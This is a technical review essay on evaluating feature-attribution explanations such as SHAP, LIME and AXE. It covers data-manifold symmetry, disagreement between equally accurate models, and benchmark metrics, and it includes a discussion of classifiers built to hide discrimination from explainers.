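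It meets the requirement even when "observed data" means only the rows in the file, because identical files produce identical attributions. For the lender, $f$ and $g$ produce the same file. If marginal values are the target and the two models are equally likely, the best estimate at (2, 2) is (1, 1), the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2). The artificial training data determine how much weight each model gets in such an average.

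The developers tested ExplainerPFN on 11 public datasets by comparing its output with the SHAP values of a random forest. The correlations ranged from 0.098 to 0.897. In a separate test on census data from Alabama, ExplainerPFN explained predictions of public health insurance coverage from age, education, income and sex. The correlation was 0.32, and ExplainerPFN overstated the contribution of age. Its estimates tended to get worse as the number of features grew.

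These correlations are hard to interpret because the reference values belong to one forest, and the paper notes that inputs and predictions don't determine a model's Shapley values. A low correlation might mean that the estimate is poor, or that the forest's attributions are unusual for a model with those predictions.

In the paper's motivating case, a proprietary system refuses someone a loan, and the applicant wants to know which factors mattered most. Chen and colleagues would say this question calls for an explanation that is "true to the model". ExplainerPFN can suggest which features are associated with refusals, but it can't tell the applicant which entries the lender's model used.

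### What people make of the explanations

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight kinds of Shapley value with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets covering pregnancy risk, German credit, income, home-equity loans and card fraud. For each case, they saw the model's risk score, the raw data and usually an explanation, which consisted of a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short sentences based on them. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

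The table shows the results as odds ratios. The accuracy and confidence ratios compare each explanation with no explanation, and the clarity ratios compare it with the average explanation. For example, a clarity ratio of 1.52 would raise a 50% chance of a "clear" rating to about 60%.

| How missing features are filled in | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every feature | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
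| Each feature's mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform: any value in a fixed range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal: all from the same random record | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal: each from its own random record | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional: from records similar to the case | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual: from altered cases with a target prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
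| Filtered: from records with predictions in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No explanation reliably improved accuracy. Conditional values raised confidence the most, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that more confidence without more accuracy could lead analysts to rely too heavily on a model. However, the estimates are imprecise. The standard error on the accuracy ratio for conditional values is 0.19, so the true ratio could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 1.4.

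Participants rated joint-marginal explanations clearest. Of the methods that sample recorded values, this one strays furthest from the data manifold, because it breaks the missing features' links to each other as well as to the known features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that explanations true to the model may be easier to follow. But the zero and uniform methods are also true to the model and ignore the data distribution, and they were among the three rated most confusing, so distance from the data doesn't explain the ratings. The difference in clarity between joint-marginal and conditional values is also uncertain, because the standard errors on their ratios are 0.19 and 0.14.

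Participants also did not see exact conditional values. The researchers trained networks to approximate each method so that they could produce explanations within milliseconds. For conditional values, the network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation only 63% of the time, compared with 82% for joint-marginal values. The researchers left out ManifoldShap because it would have been too slow for this kind of work.

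They also found no positive association between common numerical scores and human ratings of clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although many researchers assume such explanations are easier to understand.

Human ratings can't establish that an explanation is correct either. The interface didn't show how the model worked, so participants could notice a wrong attribution only if it looked implausible, and a plausible but false explanation could have scored well. The study also wasn't designed to test the requirement, which concerns pairs of models. A direct test would show people the same cases with explanations from two models that agree on the data, then ask them to predict what each model does.

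### Which purposes favour the requirement

One way to sort the purposes is to ask whether the right answer could differ between two models that agree on all realistic inputs. If the right answer must be the same, the requirement removes differences between their explanations that are only noise, but if the right answer could differ, the requirement rules out a correct answer for at least one of the models.

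The requirement suits the search for causal genes, because which genes affect a drug response doesn't depend on which of two equally good models a biologist trained. It also suits checking whether real applicants' scores track a protected attribute, whichever columns the model uses. But meeting the requirement isn't enough for either task, since conditional values, which meet it, also credit bystander genes and can miss a dependence like the one on $x_1^2$.

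The requirement is unsuitable for finding out whether a lender's model uses a banned column, listing the factors it scored, or predicting what will happen if only one entry changes. These answers differ between $f$ and $g$.

Explanations can serve different purposes within the same industry. A bank might need marginal values to explain a refusal and conditional values to study what predicts default among its customers. A fraud analyst mainly wants to know whether a real transaction is fraudulent, which is a question about the world and so seems to favour the requirement. But in the one study that measured such decisions, conditional values made people more confident but no more accurate.

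## Models that agree on the data but get different explanations

For any of these purposes, how much data-manifold symmetry matters in practice depends on how often ordinary training produces models that agree on the data but get different explanations. The controlled tests don't measure this, because researchers wrote those pairs of models by hand. Studies of *Rashomon sets*, which are sets of different models that perform about equally well on the same data, come closer. Models in the same set often get different explanations, but they can perform equally well without giving the same outputs, so this disagreement doesn't by itself show that an explanation method breaks the symmetry requirement.

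### Three causes of disagreement

Let $h = g - f$ be the difference between two models. Split it into $h_{\text{on}}$, which equals $h$ on realistic inputs and zero elsewhere, and $h_{\text{off}}$, which equals $h$ on all other inputs and zero on realistic ones. Exact Shapley values are linear in the model, so

$$\phi(g, x) - \phi(f, x) = \phi(h_{\text{on}}, x) + \phi(h_{\text{off}}, x).$$

Software often estimates Shapley values by random sampling, which adds noise as a third cause of disagreement. Only the $h_{\text{off}}$ term breaks the requirement.

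The lender's models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ return the same score for every real applicant, so the difference between their marginal attributions, (2, 0) and (0, 2), comes entirely from $h_{\text{off}}$. If instead each column takes the values −2 and 2 equally often and the two columns differ in 10% of records, the marginal attributions stay the same. But (2, −2) is now a realistic applicant, so all of the difference comes from $h_{\text{on}}$. The attributions alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a difference comes from $h_{\text{on}}$ or $h_{\text{off}}$.

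*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for models that predict the same class for an input but base that prediction on different features. It warns that low agreement between attributions does not prove that the mechanisms differ.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) shows in a simulation that models can get different explanations even without off-manifold inputs. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a linear formula with four independent features, so every record that a Shapley calculation assembles is realistic. Five kinds of model predicted the scores with low error, but their SHAP values for credit inquiries ranged from 35.6 to 41.8, and the true value was 37.5. Two of the models also reversed the order of the two least important features. Small prediction errors on the data,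 sampling noise, or both must have caused these differences.

### Models that give the same label

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared explanations on 24 public datasets for two-class prediction. The five model types were logistic regression, a random forest and three versions of gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Training each type with three random seeds on each dataset gave 360 models.

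The paper's formal definition of agreement requires two models to give the same label to every input in the dataset. The experiment used a weaker condition, including any test case that all five models labelled alike. On average, 68.3% of cases qualified. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP to explain the tree models and Kernel SHAP to explain the logistic regression, then computed the Spearman correlation between each pair of explanations, which compares the order of the features and ignores the sizes of the attributions. There were 93,510 comparisons, from ten pairs of models for each of 9,351 cases.

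The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons and below 0.3 in 18.0%. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. In 76.8% of comparisons, at least one of the top three features differed. A further experiment added neural networks and a second linear model:

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
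| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the class of model drives the disagreement, but acknowledges that the result for pairs of neural networks doesn't fit neatly.

These figures don't measure violations of the requirement, because two models can give one case the same label but disagree about many others. Suppose two independent features have mean 0 and a positive score means "approve". The models $3x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 3x_2$ both return 8 at (2, 2), where their attributions are (6, 2) and (2, 6). At (2, −1), which is just as realistic, they return 5 and −1, so only the first approves. Their explanations at (2, 2) should differ because the models behave differently on other realistic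 cases.

The paper's theorem also suggests that the models differ on the data. It states that the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement persists with unlimited data if the true relationship contains an interaction, such as an effect of education multiplied by experience. Trees can learn this product but a linear model can't, so if education and experience vary freely, the two models must return different scores for real people. Off-manifold behaviour would cause the gap only if another column let the linear model reproduce the product on the data.

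The comparison of trees with logistic regression changed the explanation software as well as the model. Repeated runs showed that sampling noise was small, with a variance of 0.007 for Kernel SHAP compared with 0.145 between models, but they can't detect a systematic difference between TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model on five datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement was only 0.078, compared with 0.261 in the main study. The paper attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, but using the same software for every model may also have contributed.

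The experiment that Thackshanaramana considers central compared the explanations of models trained on identical data. The correlation was exactly 1.000 between XGBoost models with different random seeds, and 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that XGBoost produces identical rankings for every seed unless it samples rows or columns at random, which it doesn't do by default. The experiment therefore probably compared each XGBoost model with a copy of itself, so it provides little evidence about how much explanations vary within a class of models.

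Off-manifold behaviour may still matter in some of these datasets. In 99.5% of 200 census income cases with matching labels, the top three features for XGBoost and logistic regression differed by at least one. XGBoost's were usually marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. The relationship column includes "husband" and "wife", which almost determine sex, so mixing values from different records creates combinations that hardly ever occur. The study didn't measure how much these combinations contributed to the disagreement.

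### Rankings that flip after retraining

Caraker and colleagues study what happens to a feature ranking when a developer trains the same kind of model again. They call a ranking:

- *faithful* if it matches the order of the model's attributions,
- *stable* if it is the same for every model,
- *complete* if it contains no ties.

They prove that no ranking can have all three properties if two models disagree about which of some pair of features has the larger attribution. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models, so a ranking with both properties contradicts one model's attributions. This theorem doesn't assume that the models agree on the data, unlike the earlier proof about the requirement, dummy and efficiency.

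How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how often retraining reverses two features' importance ranking. If two features play exactly the same role in the data and in training, each should rank above the other in half of the models, so their order should differ between two retrained models half the time. In a dataset of breast cancer measurements, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time across 50 XGBoost models. High correlation alone wasn't enough to make the order unstable. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order flipped only 2% of the time.

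Caraker and colleagues also trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features had its order reversed in more than 10% of the models. The share was 93% among datasets with 20 or more features, but these have many more pairs, and one unstable pair was enough for a dataset to count. None of the three correlated pairs in a dataset of LendingClub loans was unstable.

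These rankings use each feature's average absolute SHAP value over many cases. To study individual explanations, the researchers simulated a lender with five correlated measures of income. Among 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2% had a different top reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used. The income features had a correlation of only 0.7, so an applicant could realistically have a high salary and a low bonus, and the models may have disagreed about such people.

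Two controls help separate the causes. First, the researchers trained 20 neural networks on the breast cancer data, and 87% of feature pairs were unstable across them. When they explained a single network 20 times with different background samples, only 11% of pairs were unstable, and a larger background sample reduced this to 4%. Sampling noise therefore can't explain most of the disagreement. Second, they had originally evaluated each XGBoost model on a different test set, and 37% of pairs were unstable. With one fixed test set, the share fell to 23%, so a change in the evaluation data can be mistaken for a change in the model. The researchers didn't measure how much the models' scores differed on real cases in either control.

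### Do conditional values escape?

Caraker and colleagues argue that conditional Shapley values have the same problem when two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal graph. If a model ranks the first feature higher, swapping the two features gives an equally accurate model that ranks the second higher.

This argument compares models with equal *error*, not equal *outputs* as the requirement does. The argument also needs at least one model that ranks the features unequally, and there is none if the lender's columns are exact duplicates, because conditional values give each column half the credit under every model.

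The claim can hold if the columns are strongly correlated but not identical. Suppose they are standard Gaussian with correlation $\rho$, and the outcome depends equally on both. The models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ then have equal error but return different scores for real applicants. The table gives the average absolute attributions of $(x_1, x_2)$ under $f$. Under $g$, the two numbers in each pair swap.

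| Correlation | Mean squared difference between scores | Marginal importance under $f$ | Conditional importance under $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | (0.80, 0) | (0.50, 0.36) |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | (0.80, 0) | (0.41, 0.39) |
| 1 | 0 | (0.80, 0) | (0.40, 0.40) |

At a correlation of 0.99, conditional values still rank the columns in opposite orders under the two models, so the theorem applies. But the attributions hardly differ between the models, and they become equal when the models agree completely. Marginal values don't converge like this. A study that reports only rank correlations or flips would not show this difference.

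The paper's experiments on this point compare TreeSHAP's results with those from the shap package's "interventional" mode. Caraker and colleagues caution that this mode doesn't exactly implement conditional SHAP. In the terminology used here, it computes marginal values, so the experiments don't test conditional values. With a correlation of 0.9 and true effects of 1.05 and 0.95, the flip rates were 48% and 34%. Both fell to zero when the effects were 1.10 and 0.90, but another table in the paper gives a flip rate of 48% for that same setting, so the point at which rankings become stable is also uncertain.

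### Explaining many models at once

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose DASH, which averages the absolute SHAP values of independently trained models. If the lender's training produced $f$ and $g$ equally often, the average marginal attributions at (2, 2) would be (1, 1). Averaging over every model that agrees on the data had no natural range, but here the training procedure determines each model's weight. The average describes what that procedure tends to produce, so an applicant can't learn from it which column the lender's actual model used.

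Averaging can also require many models. For the most unstable breast cancer pair, the flip rate was still 30% with averages of 25 models. It fell to zero with averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models for this dataset, so each average probably contained all of them. Their formula suggests the pair needs about 120 models.

Another approach is to report a range. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes "model class reliance", which bounds a variable's importance across a set of good models. For the lender's models $x_1 + c(x_1 - x_2)$, the importance measured by shuffling the first column could be anything from zero upwards unless the analyst restricted the coefficients. That range would correctly show that the data don't determine how the model uses the two columns.

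### Checking explanations against the models' responses

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) examined whether differences between explanations reflect differences between models. Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when the correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input and checks whether the output changes as expected.

They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, Californian house prices and wine quality, and kept those with an error within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for house prices, all based on gradient boosting, and 27 tree-based models for wine. They then shifted one feature at a time in 50 test inputs and checked five relations:

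1. Shifting the top-ranked feature should change the prediction more than shifting the bottom-ranked one.
2. If two models share a top feature, shifting it should move both predictions in the same direction.
3. If two models have different top features, each model should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does.
4. Shifting a feature with almost no attribution should barely change the prediction or the explanation.
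5. The responses to the top two features should be roughly in proportion to their attributions.

The table shows how often each relation failed. For the second and third relations, the percentages cover only pairs of models that met the stated condition.

| Relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Top feature matters more | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
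| 2. Shared top feature, same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| 3. Different top features, different responses | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
| 4. Irrelevant features have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| 5. Responses in proportion | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Two models had different top SHAP features in only 10% to 12% of comparisons. In those comparisons, the third relation usually failed, about as often as it did for random attributions. Spieker and colleagues suggest that such disagreements are often artefacts of the explanation method.

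That is possible, but a failure can have other causes. SHAP compares an input with the whole population, while the test makes one shift from the current value. A feature can therefore have a large attribution even though shifting it has no effect. This can happen when the model's output has levelled off, or when the shift doesn't cross a split in a tree model. The shifted inputs may also lie outside the data, as Spieker and colleagues acknowledge.

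A method can also pass the third relation without meeting the requirement. The marginal explanations of the lender's $f$ and $g$ pass it perfectly because $f$ responds only to $x_1$ and $g$ only to $x_2$, but they break the requirement for the same reason.

### Similar accuracy after a change of geometry

In *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation*, Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues (2026) changed how a classifier measures the distance between patients' brain data. One measure adds up squared differences between the entries of two matrices, and the other compares the matrices as a whole. The choice hardly affected overall accuracy. With structural brain scans, for example, the AUC was 0.825 with one measure and 0.826 with the other.

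To explain the predictions, the researchers suppressed one brain region or channel at a time and recorded the change in the classifier's score. The importance rankings from the two measures had correlations of 0.78 for structural scans, 0.66 for functional scans and 0.84 for electrical recordings. But some individual predictions had changed too. The two versions agreed on the label for 95.3% of people with structural scans and 86.7% with functional scans, so the different rankings may reflect different behaviour on real patients.

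### How to tell the causes apart

None of these studies isolates off-manifold behaviour, mainly because none compares models that return the same scores on all realistic inputs.

| Study | How closely the models agreed on the data | Check on explainer noise |
|---|---|---|
| Thackshanaramana | Same label for each explained case | Repeated runs on one model |
| Caraker and colleagues | Same training set-up, agreement not measured | Repeated runs on one neural network |
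| Spieker and colleagues | Error within 15% of the best | Random attributions as a baseline, no repeated runs |
| Amoroso and colleagues | Similar accuracy, labels matched for 87% to 95% of people | Not needed, since the method suppresses each region in turn |
| Li | Low error | None |

Li's simulation can rule out off-manifold behaviour as a cause because its features are independent, but it can't separate the other two causes. Lin and colleagues isolated off-manifold behaviour, but only in hand-written models. For models trained in the ordinary way, the closest evidence is Hooker and Mentch's random-forest simulation, which doesn't show how common the effect is.

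Researchers could get closer to an answer with the models they already have. They could explain each model twice to measure the noise, then compare the remaining difference between explanations with the difference between the models' scores on real cases. Miroshnikov and colleagues showed that, for conditional values, the mean squared difference between attributions, summed over features, can't exceed the mean squared difference between scores. The same limit holds for marginal values when features are independent. If the difference between marginal values exceeds this limit, the excess must come from impossible or rare combinations that marginal filling-in produces too often.

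For $f$ and $g$ with a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 0.02. The conditional attributions differ by 0.01 on this measure and the marginal ones by 2, a hundred times the limit. The combinations responsible for the larger difference are rare but possible, so an analyst would still have to decide whether they count as part of the data.

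## Scoring explanations without querying the model off the data

An auditor often has several conflicting explanations of the same prediction and wants a score that shows which one to trust. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) sorted the metrics from 362 publications on evaluating explanations automatically into 41 groups, but found no consensus on which metrics to use.

Many of these metrics run the model on altered inputs, so a metric can break data-manifold symmetry. If two models agree on all realistic inputs but differ on the altered ones, the same explanation can score well for one model and badly for the other. A developer who always keeps the explanation with the best score would then be choosing based on off-manifold outputs, even if every explanation method ignored them.

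### Perturbing features and watching the output

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a software benchmark for explanation methods, include two such metrics. PGI (prediction gap on important features) adds small random noise to the $n$ features that an explanation $e$ ranks highest, holds the others fixed, and measures how far the output moves:

$$\mathrm{PGI}_n(x, f, e) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|f(x) - f(x')\big|,$$

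where $x'$ is the noisy input. PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) adds the noise to all the other features instead. A good explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. The benchmark scales features to run from 0 to 1, uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and combines the results for every possible $n$.

PGI breaks the requirement on the lender's two identical columns. With the same noise and $n = 1$, an explanation that ranks $x_1$ first has a PGI of 0.08 under $f = x_1$, 0 under $g = x_2$ and 0.88 under $k = 11x_1 - 10x_2$. Any explanation method that gives $f$ and $g$ the same top feature scores 0 for one of them, so PGI penalizes methods for meeting the requirement.

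Rawal and colleagues argue that such metrics also favour whichever explanation method uses similar perturbations. Suppose a metric checks how well an explanation predicts the model's output at altered inputs $z$ near $x$, using the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[F\big(f(z),\; f(x) + e \cdot (z - x)\big)\Big],$$

where $F$ measures the error. A method that chooses $e$ to minimize this loss gets the best possible score by construction. With squared error and Gaussian noise, that method is a form of LIME, and as the noise shrinks it becomes the plain gradient. If the altered inputs instead mix the input's values with the features' averages, using suitable weights, it becomes SHAP.

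This derivation doesn't quite fit PGI, which uses an explanation only to choose which features to perturb and doesn't check its numerical values. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, put PGI in a different family from metrics that check predicted changes. But a simpler version of the argument does apply to PGI. For $n = 1$, no method can score higher than one that perturbs each feature with the same noise PGI uses and ranks first the feature that changes the output most.

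Which explanation scores better can depend on the type of perturbation. Suppose the model is $3x_1 + x_2$ and both features have mean 0. At the input (0.1, 2), the gradient is (3, 1), which ranks $x_1$ first, while the marginal Shapley values are (0.3, 2), which rank $x_2$ first. If the metric adds noise of 0.1 to the top-ranked feature, the PGI is 0.24 for the gradient and 0.08 for the Shapley values, so the gradient scores better. If the metric instead replaced that feature with its mean, the output would change by 0.3 for the gradient and by 2 for the Shapley values, so the Shapley values would score better.

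The benchmark's results fit this pattern. The table shows PGI for logistic regression models on two datasets, home-equity credit lines and census incomes.

| Explanation method | Home-equity credit | Census income |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.039 | 0.043 |
| SHAP | 0.045 | 0.062 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| Gradient | 0.076 | 0.124 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.076 | 0.124 |
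| LIME | 0.076 | 0.126 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME are the most faithful to the model. But in their set-up, LIME and SmoothGrad sample inputs with Gaussian noise of width 0.1, as PGI does. SHAP's low scores may only mean that it measures something different.

### Earlier ways round the problem

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) addressed the problem with altered inputs before PGI did. It introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest with the average colour in every training and test image. ROAR then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. The further the new network's accuracy falls, the better ROAR rates the explanation.

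They showed why retraining matters by removing 90% of the pixels at random from images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from testing the original network on images unlike those it was trained on, rather than from lost information. Under ROAR, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradients, did much better.

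ROAR never runs the original network on an altered image, so for a given set of explanations its score can't depend on that network's off-manifold outputs. But the score doesn't depend on the network's outputs on real images either, because ROAR measures the accuracy of a newly trained network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry attributions.

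Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, proposed judging explanations at realistic points without retraining. They treat a local explanation as a simple function $g_x$ that approximates the model near $x$. The usual metric, neighborhood fidelity, takes the explanation of a real input and tests it at altered inputs nearby. Their *mirrored* version swaps the two roles. It takes explanations of altered inputs $x'$ and tests them at the real input $x$:

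$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[(f(x) - g_{x'}(x))^2\big].$$

The metric therefore uses the model's outputs only at real inputs. Li and colleagues argue that models can be unstable away from their training data, so the usual metric may score explanations higher for fitting noise unrelated to the task.

Suppose every explanation of the lender's model $f$ is the function $x_2$. With noise of 0.1 in each column, ordinary neighborhood fidelity gives an average squared error of 0.02, because the noise makes the columns differ. The mirrored version gives an error of 0, since $x_2$ equals the score for every real applicant. The mirrored version meets the requirement, but it can't penalize an explanation for using a column the model never reads.

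### Three principles

Rawal and colleagues set out three principles for metrics that score feature attributions:

- *Local contextualization:* a metric should not always favour the same explanation when the input changes.
- *Model relativism:* a metric should not always favour the same explanation when the model changes.
- *On-manifold evaluation:* an explanation's score should not change when only the model's off-manifold outputs change.

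On-manifold evaluation applies data-manifold symmetry to scores. A metric that satisfies it ranks any list of candidate explanations in the same order for two models that agree on the data. PGI and PGU violate on-manifold evaluation.

Another group of metrics compares each explanation with a supposedly correct one. For logistic regression, the OpenXAI benchmark uses the model's coefficients as the correct explanation of every prediction. These metrics violate local contextualization because they reward giving every applicant the same explanation.

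Rawal and colleagues say these metrics also violate model relativism. With two features, any explanation with $e_1 > e_2 > 0$ gets a perfect score for a model with coefficients (0.7, 0.3) and for one with (0.99, 0.01). This objection is weaker, because changing the coefficients to (0.3, 0.7) does change which explanation scores best, and the metric they propose instead also ignores the sizes of attributions.

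The lender's models are a counterexample to their claim that the coefficient-based metrics also satisfy on-manifold evaluation. $f$ and $g$ agree on every real applicant, yet their coefficients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). An explanation that ranks $x_1$ first would match the top coefficient of $f$ but not of $g$.

### How AXE works

Their metric is called AXE, for "ground-truth agnostic explanation evaluation". It treats features as important if they help to predict the model's output. The user chooses a number of features, $n$, and a number of neighbours, $k$. The calculation then has five steps:

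1. Run the model on every row of the dataset and record its predictions, each 0 or 1.
2. For the case being explained, take the $n$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
3. Using only those features, find the $k$ rows closest to the case.
4. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs on those $k$ rows.
5. Compare this with the model's actual prediction, repeat for every case, and report the share that match.

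Each case can use a different set of features, because its own explanation determines them. To avoid fixing $n$, a user can repeat the calculation for every $n$ and combine the results. AXE needs only a file of inputs and predictions, so it satisfies on-manifold evaluation even if "observed data" means only the recorded rows.

The published steps for AXE don't exclude a case from its own neighbours. With $k = 1$, each case would then recover its own prediction unless another row tied with it, so almost every explanation would score 1. An implementation has to leave the case out or search a separate set of rows.

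Rawal and colleagues used four features and five neighbours to score four explanations of a neural network's prediction that one patient had diabetes. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. Each score appears to be the share of the five neighbours who got the same prediction as the patient. If so, a different prediction for one neighbour would change a score by 0.2.

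### The four-cluster example

Rawal and colleagues compared AXE with PGI in a case where the right answer is known. They generated four clusters of 5,000 points each, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model returns 1 if $X_1$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so it never uses $X_2$. They scored two explanations of its prediction at (2, 2), one ranking $X_1$ first and the other ranking $X_2$ first.

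With $n = 1$, AXE scores the correct explanation using points whose $X_1$ is close to 2. These come from the two right-hand clusters, where the model returns 1, so the neighbours recover the prediction and the score is about 1. For the wrong explanation, it uses points whose $X_2$ is close to 2. These come from the two upper clusters, where the model returns 1 for one and 0 for the other, so the score is about 0.5. The correct explanation scored higher for every $k$ tested up to 10,000, the number of points in the two right-hand clusters.

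PGI gives the wrong explanation a score of 0, because noise in $X_2$ never changes the output. For the correct explanation, the output changes only if the noise pushes $X_1$ from 2 to below 0. With a standard deviation of 0.1 this practically never happens, so the correct explanation also scores about 0. With a standard deviation of 1 it happens 2.3% of the time, and with 2 it happens 16% of the time, but noise that large often moves the point between the clusters, where there are hardly any data.

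The comparison is a little unfair to PGI, which never ranks the wrong explanation above the right one here and only fails to distinguish them. OpenXAI also applies PGI to probabilities. If the model returned a probability that rose smoothly with $X_1$, even slight noise would be enough for PGI to distinguish the two explanations.

The result for AXE depends on having all four clusters. If we delete the ones at (−2, 2) and (2, −2), $X_1$ and $X_2$ are either both high or both low. Points with $X_2$ near 2 then all come from the cluster at (2, 2), and the wrong explanation also scores about 1.

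### Detecting deliberately misleading explanations

The main experiment used Slack and colleagues' models, which hide discrimination from LIME or SHAP. On realistic inputs, each model uses only a protected feature, which is sex in the German credit data and race in COMPAS (data on criminal defendants) and Communities and Crime. On the altered inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, it uses one or two harmless "foil" features. The experiment covered ten settings, two for German credit and four for each of the other datasets.

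Rawal and colleagues wrote each explanation by hand so that it marked a single feature as important. A metric passed if explanations that marked the protected feature scored better on average than those that marked a foil. AXE passed in all ten settings, while PGI failed in three and PGU in seven. The table shows four of the settings, with the protected feature's score first and the foil's second.

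| Model | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) | AXE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, hides from LIME | 0.032, 0.148: fail | 0.486, 0.536: pass | 1.000, 0.680: pass |
| German credit, hides from SHAP | 0.037, 0: pass | 0.475, 0.529: pass | 0.990, 0.690: pass |
| COMPAS, hides from SHAP, one foil | 0.006, 0.035: fail | 0.091, 0.077: fail | 0.968, 0.761: pass |
| Communities and Crime, hides from LIME, one foil | 0.103, 0: pass | 0.479, 0.460: fail | 1.000, 0.765: pass |

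AXE passed by a clear margin, with a smallest gap of 0.195 between the protected feature and a foil. PGI also benefited from a lenient rule for passing. In one COMPAS setting, it passed by giving the protected feature 0.006 and the foil 0, even though it gave the remaining features, which the model didn't use on realistic inputs, an average of 0.067. If the protected feature also had to score above the average of the remaining features, PGI would pass only in the four Communities and Crime settings, while AXE would still pass in all ten.

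Still, the experiment suits AXE well, because the protected feature alone determines the predictions on realistic inputs, so people who match on it nearly always have the same prediction. A harder test would include a close proxy for the protected feature. The results include only an average for the features that were neither protected nor foils, so we can't tell whether any one of them scored as well as the protected feature.

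These explanations also did not come from an explanation method. Real explanations spread credit over many features, and AXE with $n = 1$ would not distinguish one that ranked the protected feature second from one that ranked it last.

The foils' AXE scores are between 0.68 and 0.77, but a raw score of 0.7 doesn't show that an explanation is fairly good. If 70% of people get the same prediction, even a useless feature can score about 0.7, because most neighbours will have that prediction.

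### The comparison on OpenXAI

Rawal and colleagues also compared AXE with eight earlier metrics on OpenXAI. They scored six explanation methods and a set of random attributions on four datasets, using logistic regression and neural networks. AXE gave broadly similar results with 1, 3, 5 and 9 neighbours, while the metrics based on coefficients often disagreed with each other.

They report that PGI and PGU ranked random attributions particularly well, which would be a serious fault. However, in the original benchmark's results for logistic regression on the home-equity and census data, which both papers used, random attributions had the lowest PGI of any method. A difference in settings or software might explain the conflict, so the reported ranking is weak evidence against PGI. The comparison also doesn't show that AXE picked the right explanations, because nobody knows which ones were right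 for the neural networks.

### Columns that AXE can't tell apart

Suppose the lender approves everyone with a positive score. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every row, an applicant has the same neighbours on either column. AXE therefore scores $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally as explanations, whether the lender uses $f$, $g$ or $k$. If $x_1$ were the applicant's sex and $x_2$ an exact proxy, an explanation containing only the proxy would get a perfect score for a model that uses sex directly.

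Rawal and colleagues write in a second paper, from January 2026, that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes. It can do so only if no other feature predicts the model's decisions equally well.

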